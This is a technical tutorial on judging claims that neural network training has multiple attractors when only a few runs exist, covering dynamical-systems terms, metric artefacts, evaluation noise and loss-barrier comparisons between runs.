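# How to judge claims that neural network training has multiple attractors when only a few runs exist

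## What it means for training to have more than one attractor

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, in many small steps. Training involves chance at several points, so two runs with the same settings almost never end with the same weights. The resulting models usually perform about equally well, but occasionally one run produces a working model and another, with identical settings, produces a useless one. Researchers who see this tend to describe it in terms from dynamical systems theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how states change under a given rule. They write that the training is bistable, that it has two basins of attraction, or that a separatrix divides success from failure.

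Claims of multiple attractors often rest on a few training runs. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained an agent built on an 8-billion-parameter language model three times with the same recipe. Two of the agents collapsed to zero task success and the third ended at 85%, so Wang called the recipe "bistable". Other small samples look similar. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports results for eight language models that differed only in initial weights and data order. Five had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error on text, where lower is better) between 19.0 and 19.7, and the other three had perplexities of 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5.

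Sometimes all the runs fail, though. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) studies group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that scores each sampled answer against others in its group. At every learning rate that led to collapse, three runs with different seeds collapsed in the same batch. In that setting, the failed state may well be the only one training can reach.

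### Runs, seeds and training states

A run is one complete training of a model under a fixed configuration. Its seed is the number that initialises the random choices: initial weights, data order, random changes to the training examples and, in reinforcement learning, the sampling of the model's own answers. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) compares sets of 4,000 runs over 64 epochs (passes through the training data). Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.160% when every source of randomness varied and 0.158% when only the initial weights did. After a single epoch, one source alone still gave 25 to 40% less variance than all of them together. Given enough steps, a small disturbance from any source grows until runs differ almost as much as if every source had varied, so holding one source fixed does not make runs alike.

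Runs can also differ for a reason the seed does not control. Graphics processors may add up numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding errors. In one test in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), this changed the output of a single operation by 0.003%. Switching the effect off reduces speed by about 15% with the library that paper tests. These small differences grow during training, as those from other sources do. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that the weights of otherwise identical runs diverged within 100 steps on a graphics processor but matched exactly on an ordinary processor. According to *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026), Pham and colleagues traced differences of up to 2.9% in overall accuracy to such implementation factors alone.

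In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026), five of eight runs with identical code collapsed. However, one seed, 12345, collapsed on one model of graphics card and trained well on another. A seed is a label for a set of random choices, not a starting point that always leads to the same outcome, so claims about attractors can't treat "seed 12345 collapses" as a fact about the training dynamics.

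A dynamical description of training should track the training state, which is everything that determines how training continues apart from fresh randomness. This includes the optimizer's internal variables as well as the weights. Adam, a common optimizer, scales each step by running averages of past gradients, so two copies of the same weights with different averages get different updates at the next step. The training state also includes the position in the schedule, which sets the current learning rate.

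### Training as a random map

In its simplest form, stochastic gradient descent, each training step follows the rule

new weights = old weights − learning rate × noisy gradient.

Training reduces the loss, a measure of the network's error, by stepping against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Computing the gradient over all the data takes too much computation, so each step uses a small random batch. *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2024) writes the step as x⁺ = x − η G(x; ω), where x is the current state of the network's weights, x⁺ the next state, η the learning rate, ω a fresh random draw, and G the true gradient plus an error that averages to zero. This rule is a random map, because the same state can lead to many next states depending on the batch. If every step used all the data, it would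 be an ordinary map, with only one next state for each state. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) gives a more general version, in which the learning rate changes from step to step and a further factor represents optimizers such as Adam.

One dimension is enough to show what the borrowed vocabulary means. Take a single weight x and let it change at the rate

x′ = x − x³.

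Noise-free gradient descent on the loss (x² − 1)²/4 changes x at the rate x − x³. The loss has two valleys, at −1 and +1, separated by a hill of height 1/4 at 0. Between 0 and 1, x is larger than x³, so x rises, while above 1 it is smaller than x³, so x falls. Every positive start therefore ends at +1 and, by symmetry, every negative start ends at −1. These two points are attractors, meaning that nearby states move towards them and stay close. The set of starting states that lead to an attractor is its basin of attraction, so the basin of +1 is the positive numbers and the basin of −1 is the negative numbers. The boundary between the basins, called the separatrix, is the point 0. A run that starts exactly at 0 stays there, but the slightest displacement sends it to one of the attractors. A system with two attractors under the same rule is called bistable.

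Suppose the starts follow a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. A start is positive with probability 0.69, so about 69% of runs end at +1 and 31% at −1. These percentages depend on both where the boundary lies and how we choose the starts. If we moved the mean of the starts to 0, the share of runs ending at +1 would drop to 50%, even though the dynamics would be the same.

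With many weights, the separatrix is a surface instead of a point. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025) give a two-dimensional example in *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes*. It has three minima and two saddles (points that are a minimum along one direction and a maximum along another). The boundaries are the curves of starting points from which noise-free descent ends at a saddle, and they divide the plane into three basins.

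Basins depend on step size as well as on the loss. If the run starts at 4 and moves in steps with learning rate 0.1 instead of smoothly, the first step overshoots to −2 and the run ends at −1, even though it started on the positive side. Farid notes that in the same double well, the two minima stop being stable at a learning rate of 1, and near 1.6 the iterate hops chaotically between the wells. Changing the learning rate can therefore create, move or destroy attractors on an unchanged loss surface.

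### What gradient noise changes

With random kicks of intensity D, the double well becomes dx = (x − x³)dt + √(2D) dW, where W is Brownian motion. Without noise, a run that starts at 0.1 always reaches +1. With D = 0.01, it reaches +1 first in about 84% of attempts; in the others, a few early kicks carry it across 0 and it settles near −1. The sharp boundary has become a strip, extending roughly √D on either side, where the outcome depends on chance. One can measure this with forks, which are several continuations from one saved training state with different later randomness. The share of forks that end in a given outcome is the commitment probability of that state. In the example, the overall outcome rate is still 69% because few starts fall inside the strip.

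Noise can also carry a run out of a well after it has settled there. Kramers' formula from statistical physics, which Farid applies to this well, gives a mean waiting time of about 4.4 × exp(1/(4D)) before a run crosses to the other side, where D is the noise level. At D = 0.06 that is about 290 time units. Halving the noise to 0.03 raises it to about 18,500, and at D = 0.01 it exceeds 10¹¹. A state is metastable if a run stays in it for a long time but eventually leaves. An observer who watches for only 50 time units cannot tell the well at D = 0.06 from a permanent one.

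Taken to its end, this argument removes the distinction between separate attractors. With a constant learning rate, stochastic gradient descent does not converge. Azizian and colleagues show in the 2024 paper that, in the long run, it spends almost all its time near the minima of an energy that depends on the loss and the noise, with the learning rate acting as temperature. The minimum that the run visited first no longer matters, and the two attractors are two regions of high probability in a single distribution. But reaching the lowest minimum may take a long time. In the 2025 paper, the expected number of steps grows like exp(E/η), where η is the learning rate and E depends on the start, the heights that the run may have to climb, and the strength of the noise. With a small learning rate, this can be far more steps than any real training budget allows.

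The result also needs noise strong enough to push a run uphill over the barrier. In the double well, the downhill pull peaks at 0.385. If steps are small and the error in the gradient can never exceed that value, no run crosses, and the starting point permanently determines which well a run ends up in. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) makes the general point that training cannot be expected to have a unique long-run distribution. Separate regions of weight space may each have their own.

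### Where the description fits real training poorly

Farid reviews about 200 papers and marks each correspondence between language models and nonlinear dynamics as proved, measured or conjectured. For training, the main weak spot in the correspondence is that the rule changes during the run. The learning rate follows a schedule and the statistics of the data may shift, which makes the system non-autonomous. The textbook definition of an attractor assumes a fixed rule that runs forever. A run whose learning rate falls to zero stops wherever it happens to be, even halfway down a slope, and an observer may mistake that point for an attractor. A falling learning rate also weakens the noise, so a well that runs can escape early in training may hold all of them later. The rate of escape in practice is unknown, and Farid points out that researchers have not yet measured which escape law, if any,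 holds in language model pretraining.

Good weights seldom sit at isolated points. *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* (2024) describes networks that keep drifting slowly outwards inside a region of low loss, and says that independent starts are unlikely to reach the same minimum. Counting every distinct final set of weights as an attractor would then give as many attractors as runs. In *Visualising Basins of Attraction*, Bosman, Engelbrecht and Helbig (2019) cite earlier work that instead assigns distant minima to one basin if a flat region connects them. They also warn against using plain distance to judge whether minima share a basin, because distances all become similar in a space with very many dimensions.

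Even for tiny networks, the number of local minima has been hard to settle. Bosman and colleagues describe the disagreement over XOR, a toy problem that a network with two hidden units can solve. One author claimed that its loss surface has no local minima, and a year later others claimed that the stationary points are saddles. A more recent study found that local minima do exist and become more numerous as the hidden layer grows. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) proves that a loss with a weight-decay term, a penalty on large weights, can have no stationary points at all, even though gradient descent keeps lowering it.

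It therefore seems wiser to treat an attractor of training as a region of states and to recognise it by what the model does. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* gives this some support, since the weights need not converge, but quantities computed from the learned function can settle into a stable distribution wherever training starts. Whether two runs count as reaching the same attractor then depends on the outcome measure, the quantity used to compare them.

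The training horizon, the step at which a run stops and someone records its outcome, also matters. The GRPO scaling paper is careful about this. At its two lowest learning rates, three seeds trained stably for 500 steps, but that is shorter than the paper's own time scale for collapse. These runs therefore show that the result is consistent across seeds, but not whether training stays stable in the long run.

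The following definitions take these limits into account.

| Term | Working definition | In the double well |
|---|---|---|
| Training state | Weights, optimizer state and position in the schedule | The value of x |
| Attractor | A set of training states that nearby states move towards and then stay close to, at least up to a stated horizon | −1 and +1 |
| Basin of attraction | The starting states from which training reaches a given attractor; with noise, those from which nearly all forks do | Negative and positive x |
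| Separatrix | The boundary between two basins; with noise, the states with a commitment probability near one half | 0 |
| Bistability | Two attractors under one and the same set of training conditions | True of x′ = x − x³ |
| Metastable state | A state that training stays in for a long time but eventually leaves | Either well at D = 0.06 |
| Absorbing state | A state that training does not leave once it has entered | Either well, if the noise can never carry x over the hill |
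| Bimodality | A distribution of outcomes with two peaks | End points piled up at −1 and +1 |

### Two peaks and two attractors

Bimodality is a property of a sample of runs, while bistability is a property of the dynamics. Authors often infer one from the other, but the double well shows that neither implies the other.

Two attractors can easily produce one peak. If the starts have mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, only about one in 30,000 is negative, so practically every run ends at +1, although the attractor at −1 is still there. A badly chosen measure has the same effect. The loss is 0 in both wells, so a histogram of final losses would show a single spike. A small sample can also produce one peak. With the original starts, three runs all land in the same well 36% of the time.

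A histogram of final states can have two peaks even when each run has only one attractor. Adding a constant to the equation tilts the landscape, giving x′ = x − x³ + h, and one of the two wells disappears once h rises above 0.385 or falls below −0.385. Suppose an unrecorded condition, such as the model of graphics card, sets h to +0.5 in half of the runs and to −0.5 in the rest. The first half end at 1.19 and the others at −1.19, wherever they start, so the histogram has two clean peaks.

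Stopping runs too early can also make one attractor look like two, even without a hidden condition. At h = 0.39, the left well has just vanished, but runs still move very slowly through the place where it was, which dynamicists call a ghost. When the starting points have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, about 15% of the runs are still on the left at time 10, most of them near −0.6, while nearly all the others have reached 1.16. By time 40, every run is at 1.16.

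Noise can also make runs that end up in the same place look like different kinds of run. In their 2025 paper, Azizian and colleagues started 500 runs per learning rate near one minimum of their two-dimensional example and recorded how long each took to reach the lowest minimum. The arrival times form two peaks because some runs go there directly, while others first fall into a third minimum and have to climb out. All the runs eventually reach the lowest minimum, but stopping the experiment between the two peaks would have led an observer to report two kinds of run.

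### Five claims of rising strength

A sentence such as "training is bistable" can stand for any of several assertions, and different observations would refute each.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Runs differ | Runs under one configuration end further apart than repeated evaluations of a single model | Outcomes that agree to within evaluation noise |
| 2. Outcomes form separate groups | Outcomes gather in two ranges with little between them | Further runs that fill the gap, or that scatter without forming a second cluster |
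| 3. The groups last | Runs stay in their group when training continues under the same conditions | Runs that move from one group to the other |
| 4. The starting state decides the outcome under identical conditions | Nearly all forks from some training states reach one outcome, and nearly all forks from others reach the other | Forks that split at the same rate whatever the state, or a difference in conditions that accounts for the groups |
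| 5. The boundary has been located | A surface or measurable quantity, named in advance, sorts states by their outcome | States on one side that regularly end with the outcome of the other |

The eight models of *Through the Looking Glass* plainly differ, but the count of five good runs and three bad ones makes the split into two groups look clearer than it is. The good runs are close together, while the bad ones range from 24.4 to 39.5, a spread about eight times the gap between the good runs and the nearest bad one. That looks like one cluster and some outliers. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) shows why it also matters whether a difference persists. Of four runs that differed only by seed, two diverged and a third had a sudden loss spike but soon recovered. If that run had been stopped at the spike, it would have been counted as a third failure.

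Only the claim about the starting state should be called bistability, and the starting state need not be the initial weights. If every run of the noisy double well starts at exactly 0, half go left and half go right, and with weak noise they stay there, so the initial state does not determine which side a run ends up on. A little later the runs' states differ, and nearly all forks from those later states would end up on the same side as the parent run. Testing for bistability therefore requires saving states during training and continuing each one several times with the same data, schedule and hardware. A related test checks for hysteresis, which means that the final state depends on the direction from which a setting was approached.

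Failing to find groups refutes only the claim that outcomes form groups under that way of starting. Training may still be bistable, since all the starts may lie in one basin. The strongest claim, that a boundary has been located, requires much more evidence than a pair of states that lead to different outcomes. Such a pair shows that a boundary passes somewhere between them. In the double well, this narrows its location to an interval on a line, but in a network with billions of weights the boundary is a surface, and a single crossing point reveals almost nothing about its shape.

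## Choosing an outcome measure that does not create the split

The choice of scale can by itself make outcomes fall into separate groups. Suppose three runs train a model to write answers of 40 tokens (word fragments), and the trained models get 90%, 99% and 99.9% of tokens right. Each makes a tenth as many errors as the one before, so they are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale of error rate. Many benchmarks, however, use exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if every token is right. If errors at different tokens are independent, a model with per-token accuracy p gets the whole answer right with probability p⁴⁰. The three runs then score about 1%, 67% and 96%, which looks like one failure and two successes.

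With a different answer length, a different run stands out.

| Tokens right | Wrong tokens per 40 | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 40 tokens | Exact match, 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 59% | 1% | 0% |
| 99% | 0.4 | 95% | 67% | 2% |
| 99.9% | 0.04 | 99.5% | 96% | 67% |

One run lags behind two good ones on 5-token answers, but on 400-token answers one run works and two seem to have collapsed. Errors aren't fully independent, since one wrong digit often leads to another, but treating them as independent is accurate enough to show the problem.

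Training more runs doesn't remove the effect. Suppose the per-token error rates of many runs are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.03% to 30%. On 40-token answers, 24% of the runs would score below 10% and 31% would score above 90%, while each ten-point band in between would hold only about 5.5% on average. The histogram of scores would have two peaks even though the error rates form one broad group. With only three of these runs, there would be about a one in eight chance that every score was below 10% or above 90%, with at least one of each.

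### Floors, ceilings and cut-offs

Exact match also gives very different models nearly the same score at the bottom of the scale. On 40-token answers, a model that gets 80% of its tokens right and one that gets 50% right both score practically zero, so both would count as collapsed. At the top, two nearly perfect models have almost the same success rate even if one makes a tenth as many errors as the other.

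A small test set makes the floor worse. With 32 test items, the lowest score above zero is 3.1%, and a model whose true success rate is 1.5% scores exactly zero 62% of the time. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) found this kind of false floor in GPT-3 models. The smaller models had seemed unable to do arithmetic, but with more test questions, every model scored above chance.

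Pass/fail cut-offs raise a similar problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a binary benchmark as the probability that an underlying score Z exceeds a threshold τ. The benchmark can jump even when Z improves gradually. The jump is sharper when the items are similar in difficulty, because a small improvement in Z then lets the model pass nearly all of them at once.

Researchers often apply another cut-off to whole runs, such as calling a run "collapsed" if its success rate is under 50%. This always produces two classes, even from a smooth spread, so a count such as "two of three collapsed" does not show whether there was a gap. Runs near the cut-off can also land on the wrong side of it. A model with a true success rate of 55% scores below 50% about 23% of the time on 32 episodes, and about 10% of the time on 140.

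A gap between runs is more convincing if it looks large on several reasonable scales. Switching from exact match to the logarithm of the error rate, for instance, can stretch or shrink the gap, but no run will move into it if the new scale keeps the runs in the same order.

### The dispute over abrupt abilities

The best-known argument about metric artefacts concerns model size rather than repeated training. In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities are absent in small language models and appear abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps mostly come from the metric. They gave multiplication and addition problems to four GPT-3 models ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits rose sharply with size, but the number of token edits needed to correct the same answers fell smoothly.

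"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two metrics. One is exact string match, and the other gives a model 1 if it puts the highest probability on the correct option and 0 otherwise. For Google's LaMDA models, the sudden jumps in performance disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the correct answer.

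This argument also applies to models that differ only by seed, because a metric scores their outputs in the same way. It shows that a metric can create a jump, but not that every jump has this cause.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested the explanation on models they trained themselves. On MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each, accuracy stayed near the 25% expected from guessing and rose only after the training loss fell to about 2.2. The threshold remained when they replaced accuracy with the probability the model gave to the correct answer. The result with the Brier score was less clear, because the score also improved before the threshold. Du and colleagues discount this because a better Brier score does not always mean better performance on the task. That seems fair, but the two continuous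 measures still conflict on whether anything changed before the threshold.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects to the statistic Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps, which divides the overall change by the size of a typical step. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% give a value of 8.5, below the threshold for emergence, even though the last step is obviously a jump. The survey also lists tasks, including modular arithmetic and French–English translation, where it argues discontinuities remain.

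Some splits between seeds also remain when the metric changes. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) still found separate clusters of runs under a continuous loss. A more recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that metric choice explains some of the reported jumps but not all, and that researchers still cannot say in general which jumps reflect a real change in the model's internal mechanisms. A split is therefore weak evidence of separate groups if it appears only under exact match, and stronger evidence if it also appears in a continuous measure of the same behaviour.

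But the continuous measure has to measure that behaviour specifically, because a broader one can hide a split, as the loss does in the double well. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) breaks the loss into components and finds sudden changes in these components for groups of examples whose ordinary loss curves are smooth. In some components, the loss fell for one group of examples while it rose for another.

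### Evaluation noise and differences between runs

Even a good measure gives only a noisy reading of each final model. If a model succeeds with probability p and we test it on N independent episodes, its score has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/N).

At 50% success, the standard error of a measured success rate is about 8.8 percentage points for 32 episodes and 4.2 points for 140. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is √2 times larger, or 12.5 and 6.0 points. If we tested three equally good models on 32 separate episodes each, the best and worst scores would be about 15 points apart on average, so a spread of that size is not evidence that the runs differ. But this kind of noise cannot explain the gap between 0% and 85% in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*.

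The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%, where collapsed runs score. At exactly 0% or 100%, it gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian interval. The 95% Wilson interval reaches up to 10.7% for a model that fails all 32 episodes, and up to 2.7% for one that fails all 140. They also warn that related questions, such as several about one passage of text, are not independent, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of questions. Resampling the test items with the bootstrap does not solve these problems. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, advises against bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items, and the accompanying software reports no statistics below 15.

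Running the evaluation again on the same questions reveals only part of the noise. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Suppose one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right, another gets 52, and both always give the same answers. Repeating the test would reproduce the two-point gap. But across fresh sets of 100 questions, each model's score would vary with a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the gap is weak evidence about which model is better.

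Testing all runs on the same items and comparing them item by item makes smaller differences detectable, because a hard item tends to be hard for every run. Sida Wang reports that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models scoring near 50% have to differ by about 11 points for a significant result without item-by-item comparison, and by about 8 points with it. Averaging several answers per problem as well lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

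Subtracting the noise variance from the observed variance gives a rough estimate of the variance from real differences between runs. For example, if runs tested on 32 episodes each have a standard deviation of 12 points around a mean of 50%, the noise has a standard deviation of 8.8 points, and the real differences have one of √(12² − 8.8²), or about 8 points. This subtracts too much if all the runs face the same episodes, because drawing easy or hard episodes then moves all the scores together.

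### Do lucky seeds stay lucky?

Keller Jordan's *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (ICLR 2024) makes this separation with far more runs than most researchers could do. Jordan trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, 60,000 times at each of four training durations. After 64 epochs, the mean accuracy was 94.42%, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The top quarter of runs on one half did only 0.02% better than average on the other, and the best run on the first half was not above average on the second.

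The paper also estimates the true spread between runs, meaning how much their accuracy would differ on an unlimited supply of new images. For each test image, Jordan calculated the share of runs that classified it correctly. Given these shares, accuracy would have a standard deviation of 0.145% if errors on different images were independent. The observed standard deviation was 0.149%, and the small excess corresponds to a true standard deviation of about 0.033%. Almost all of the observed spread was therefore noise from the finite test set. For runs of only 4 epochs, the standard deviation would have been 0.22% under independence, but the observed value was 0.56% and the estimated true value was 0.52%.

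Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a particular task, can also produce real differences. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The estimated true standard deviation was 0.21% for the smaller model and 2.08% for the larger one. Testing on data unlike the training set had a similar effect. Across 1,000 classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs, the true standard deviation was 0.034% on ordinary test photographs but 0.257% on sketches of the same kinds of object, a difference Jordan could not explain.

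Later studies have found large seed effects in fine-tuning, although most report raw spreads that include evaluation noise. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) compares five seeds on standard language tasks and reports accuracy variances of up to 18.2, a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. No seed was consistently better across tasks. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the most extreme case was a small Llama model whose harmfulness score after fine-tuning was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. That difference reflects random sampling of the model's answers as well as randomness in training.

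Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, used three seeds to train a model to reason in Greek and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 questions. They put the error from the choice of questions at ±3.4 points, so the low run is probably worse than the others. They suggest that roughly one run in three may fail like this, but three runs cannot establish that rate. Even their estimate of the standard deviation across seeds, 4.4 points, has a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7.

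Jordan's result is thus a good default assumption for fully trained models tested on data similar to their training data. It doesn't justify dismissing large differences between runs in fine-tuning or on unfamiliar data, where claims of multiple attractors often arise.

### Choosing the measure in practice

Researchers should write down the measure, the test items and the boundary between classes before they see any final scores. The boundary should come from outside the results, for example from the guessing level or the model's score before training. Otherwise it is too easy to find a convincing boundary afterwards. If three scores are drawn uniformly from a range, with no underlying groups, there is a 50% chance that the larger gap between neighboring scores is at least three times the smaller one. Runs whose uncertainty intervals include the boundary should go in an "unclear" class, and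 the individual scores should be reported alongside the class counts. In a later experiment, Kirouane and Petrocheilos set a target before training and then had to report that a gain of 9.1 points fell short of it. Without the target, they could have presented the same gain as a success.

The next step is to add a continuous version of the measure, such as the log-probability the model gives to the correct answer when one is known. For an agent, the share of subgoals completed may work better than a pass or fail for the whole task. Plotting error rates on a logarithmic scale can also help, and would have shown the three runs in the opening example as evenly spaced.

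The number of items needed depends on the size of the gap being measured. If two runs both score near 50%, measuring the difference between them with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes about 200 independent episodes per run. All runs should face the same items, preferably with several answers per item. Splitting the items in half provides a simple check, because a real gap between two runs should appear in both halves. Extra episodes make each score more precise, but they do not increase the number of runs.

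Finally, researchers should measure the mechanism in a way that could contradict the score. Of two agents with zero success, one may repeat a single answer while the other tries many approaches that all fail. The entropy of their outputs, which measures how varied the outputs are, would tell the two agents apart. Response length can show whether a model is stopping early or reaching the length limit.

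Testing which rule a model learned can be even more informative. Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order. On test sentences where the two rules disagree, a model that follows the grammatical rule scores 100% and one that follows the word-order rule scores 0%. A model that scores 0% has therefore learned a consistent rule, and it would be a mistake to call it collapsed.

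Such measures can greatly change the interpretation of the Greek models' results. The low-scoring run left out the requested final answer line in 41% of its responses, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two, so formatting may explain part of its deficit. Elsewhere in the same study, a fine-tuned model scored 83.3% on mathematics and its base model 92.9%, but among responses that included the answer line, the scores were 95.8% and 96.0%. In another case, changing the seed cut the share of true statements that a model recognised as true from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model had started to answer "unknown" instead. Kirouane and Petrocheilos attribute this to a shift in the model's preferred answer rather than a loss of ability. In the three-seed comparison, neither language nor length would have singled out the low run, since all the runs reasoned in Greek, with typical lengths between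 132 and 152 words.

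## Comparing runs by their weights, loss barriers and plotted trajectories

Some researchers compare the final weights of two runs instead of their scores. The simplest measure is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between corresponding weights. A distance of zero means the networks are identical, but a large distance is little evidence that they behave differently, because networks with very different weights can compute the same function.

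A network that adds the outputs of two hidden units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), computes |x|, the absolute value of x. Swapping the two units changes the input weights from (1, −1) to (−1, 1) but doesn't change the network's output. Larger networks have many more of these equivalent orderings. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) calculates that a network with three hidden layers of 512 units has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ of them. Chance determines which one a run ends up with.

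The distance between runs can mislead even without such duplicates. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) analyses noisy descent in a bowl with a single minimum. In a space with very many dimensions, the run never settles at the minimum but wanders at a nearly fixed distance from it. That distance is 1/√(α(2 − α)) times the typical length of a random kick, where α is the fraction of the remaining distance that each step removes. With α = 0.01, it is about 7 kick lengths. Random directions in such a space are almost perpendicular, so two independent runs would end up about 10 kick lengths apart despite sharing one bowl.

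### The loss barrier

A more informative test is to mix the weights of two networks in different proportions and measure the loss of each mixture. For networks with weights θ_A and θ_B, the loss barrier is

B(θ_A, θ_B) = max over λ from 0 to 1 of [ L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − (1 − λ)L(θ_A) − λL(θ_B) ].

The loss barrier is the greatest height of the loss, along the straight path between two networks' weights, above a straight line between the two end values. If it is close to zero, the networks are "linearly mode-connected". In the example above, the mixture returns |1 − 2λ|·|x|, so the halfway network returns zero for every input. With squared error on the inputs 1 and −1, the loss climbs from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, even though the two networks compute the same function.

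Papers on barriers often use "basin" in a different sense from the one defined earlier. *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) places two networks in the same basin if the classification error does not rise along the line between them. A basin in this sense is a region of low error, while a basin of attraction is a set of starting states. A paper that reports "two basins" may therefore contain no evidence about where training goes from any given start.

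The choice of barrier formula matters when one run has failed. Ainsworth and colleagues subtract the average of the two end losses, which is reasonable when those losses are nearly equal. But suppose a collapsed run has a loss of 3, a working run has a loss of 1, and the loss falls steadily along the line from the first to the second. Their formula gives a barrier of 3 − 2 = 1 even though the loss never rises along the way, while the formula above gives 0.

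Loss barriers are also harder to measure in reinforcement learning, because the training data come from the current model and so there is no fixed loss surface. One would first have to choose a fixed test, such as the failure rate on a set list of tasks, and the barrier would depend on that choice.

### Correcting for the order of hidden units

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues conjectured in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (2021) that most barriers come from the arbitrary order of hidden units. If so, reordering the units of one network to match the other should remove the barrier.

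Ainsworth and colleagues developed three ways to find a suitable order for the units. The first runs both networks on the same data and pairs the units whose outputs are most alike. The second pairs units with similar weights. This is harder because reordering one layer also changes the inputs of the next, so the method matches one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, and repeats until the order stops changing. The third searches for an order that gives a low loss for the network halfway between the two. It worked best but needed far more computation.

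With these methods, the barrier vanished for networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and for ResNets (a common type of image network) on CIFAR-10, but the ResNets only after Ainsworth and colleagues made them much wider than usual. On ImageNet the barrier shrank by 67%. Because no one can search all the possible orders, a barrier that remains after alignment is only an upper limit on the smallest achievable barrier.

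Later results are mixed. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) reports a much bigger drop in performance from the method than Ainsworth and colleagues did. *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?* (2024) cites work in which convolutional networks usually remained unconnected after alignment. However, *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* considers symmetries (changes that leave a network's function intact) other than reordering, and finds paths with low or zero barriers between independently trained GPT-2 language models. Whether researchers find a barrier between two networks can therefore depend on which symmetries they correct for.

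*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes weak and strong forms of the conjecture that reordering neurons can remove the loss barriers between trained networks. The weak form allows each pair of networks its own reordering, while the stronger forms require one reordering per network that works for all pairs. Low barriers after pairwise alignment support only the weak form, so they don't show that more than two runs fit into one common low-loss region.

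### Why a barrier does not establish two attractors

Networks that perform equally well usually have a loss barrier between them. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small image classifiers from the same initial weights, with the same data order and no other source of randomness. Changing a single weight in one copy at the start of training produced a barrier between the trained networks. The same change made 0.5% of the way through training had a much smaller effect. Reordering the units did not reduce the barriers, which suggests that the copies had learned somewhat different functions. However, a better alignment method might have found a match.

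Treating every barrier as a boundary between attractors would give nearly every run its own attractor, as counting distinct final weights would. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) similarly concludes from the wider literature that straight low-loss paths typically require either shared early training or aligned units. For example, Fort and colleagues found that copies of a network that shared the first two or three epochs ended in the same low-error region. So a barrier between a collapsed run and a successful one is unremarkable until someone has measured the barriers between successful runs for comparison.

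Two runs with a barrier on the straight line between them may still be connected by a curved low-loss path. For example, the loss (x² + y² − 1)²/4 extends the earlier double well to two dimensions. Along the x-axis it equals the double well, but in the plane its minima form a circle, and noise can carry a run around the circle from one of the original minima to the other without any rise in loss. Fort and colleagues similarly describe the low-loss region of real networks as a set of intersecting high-dimensional basins. Earlier studies they review found curved low-loss paths between independently trained networks, although the straight paths between those networks nearly always crossed a barrier.

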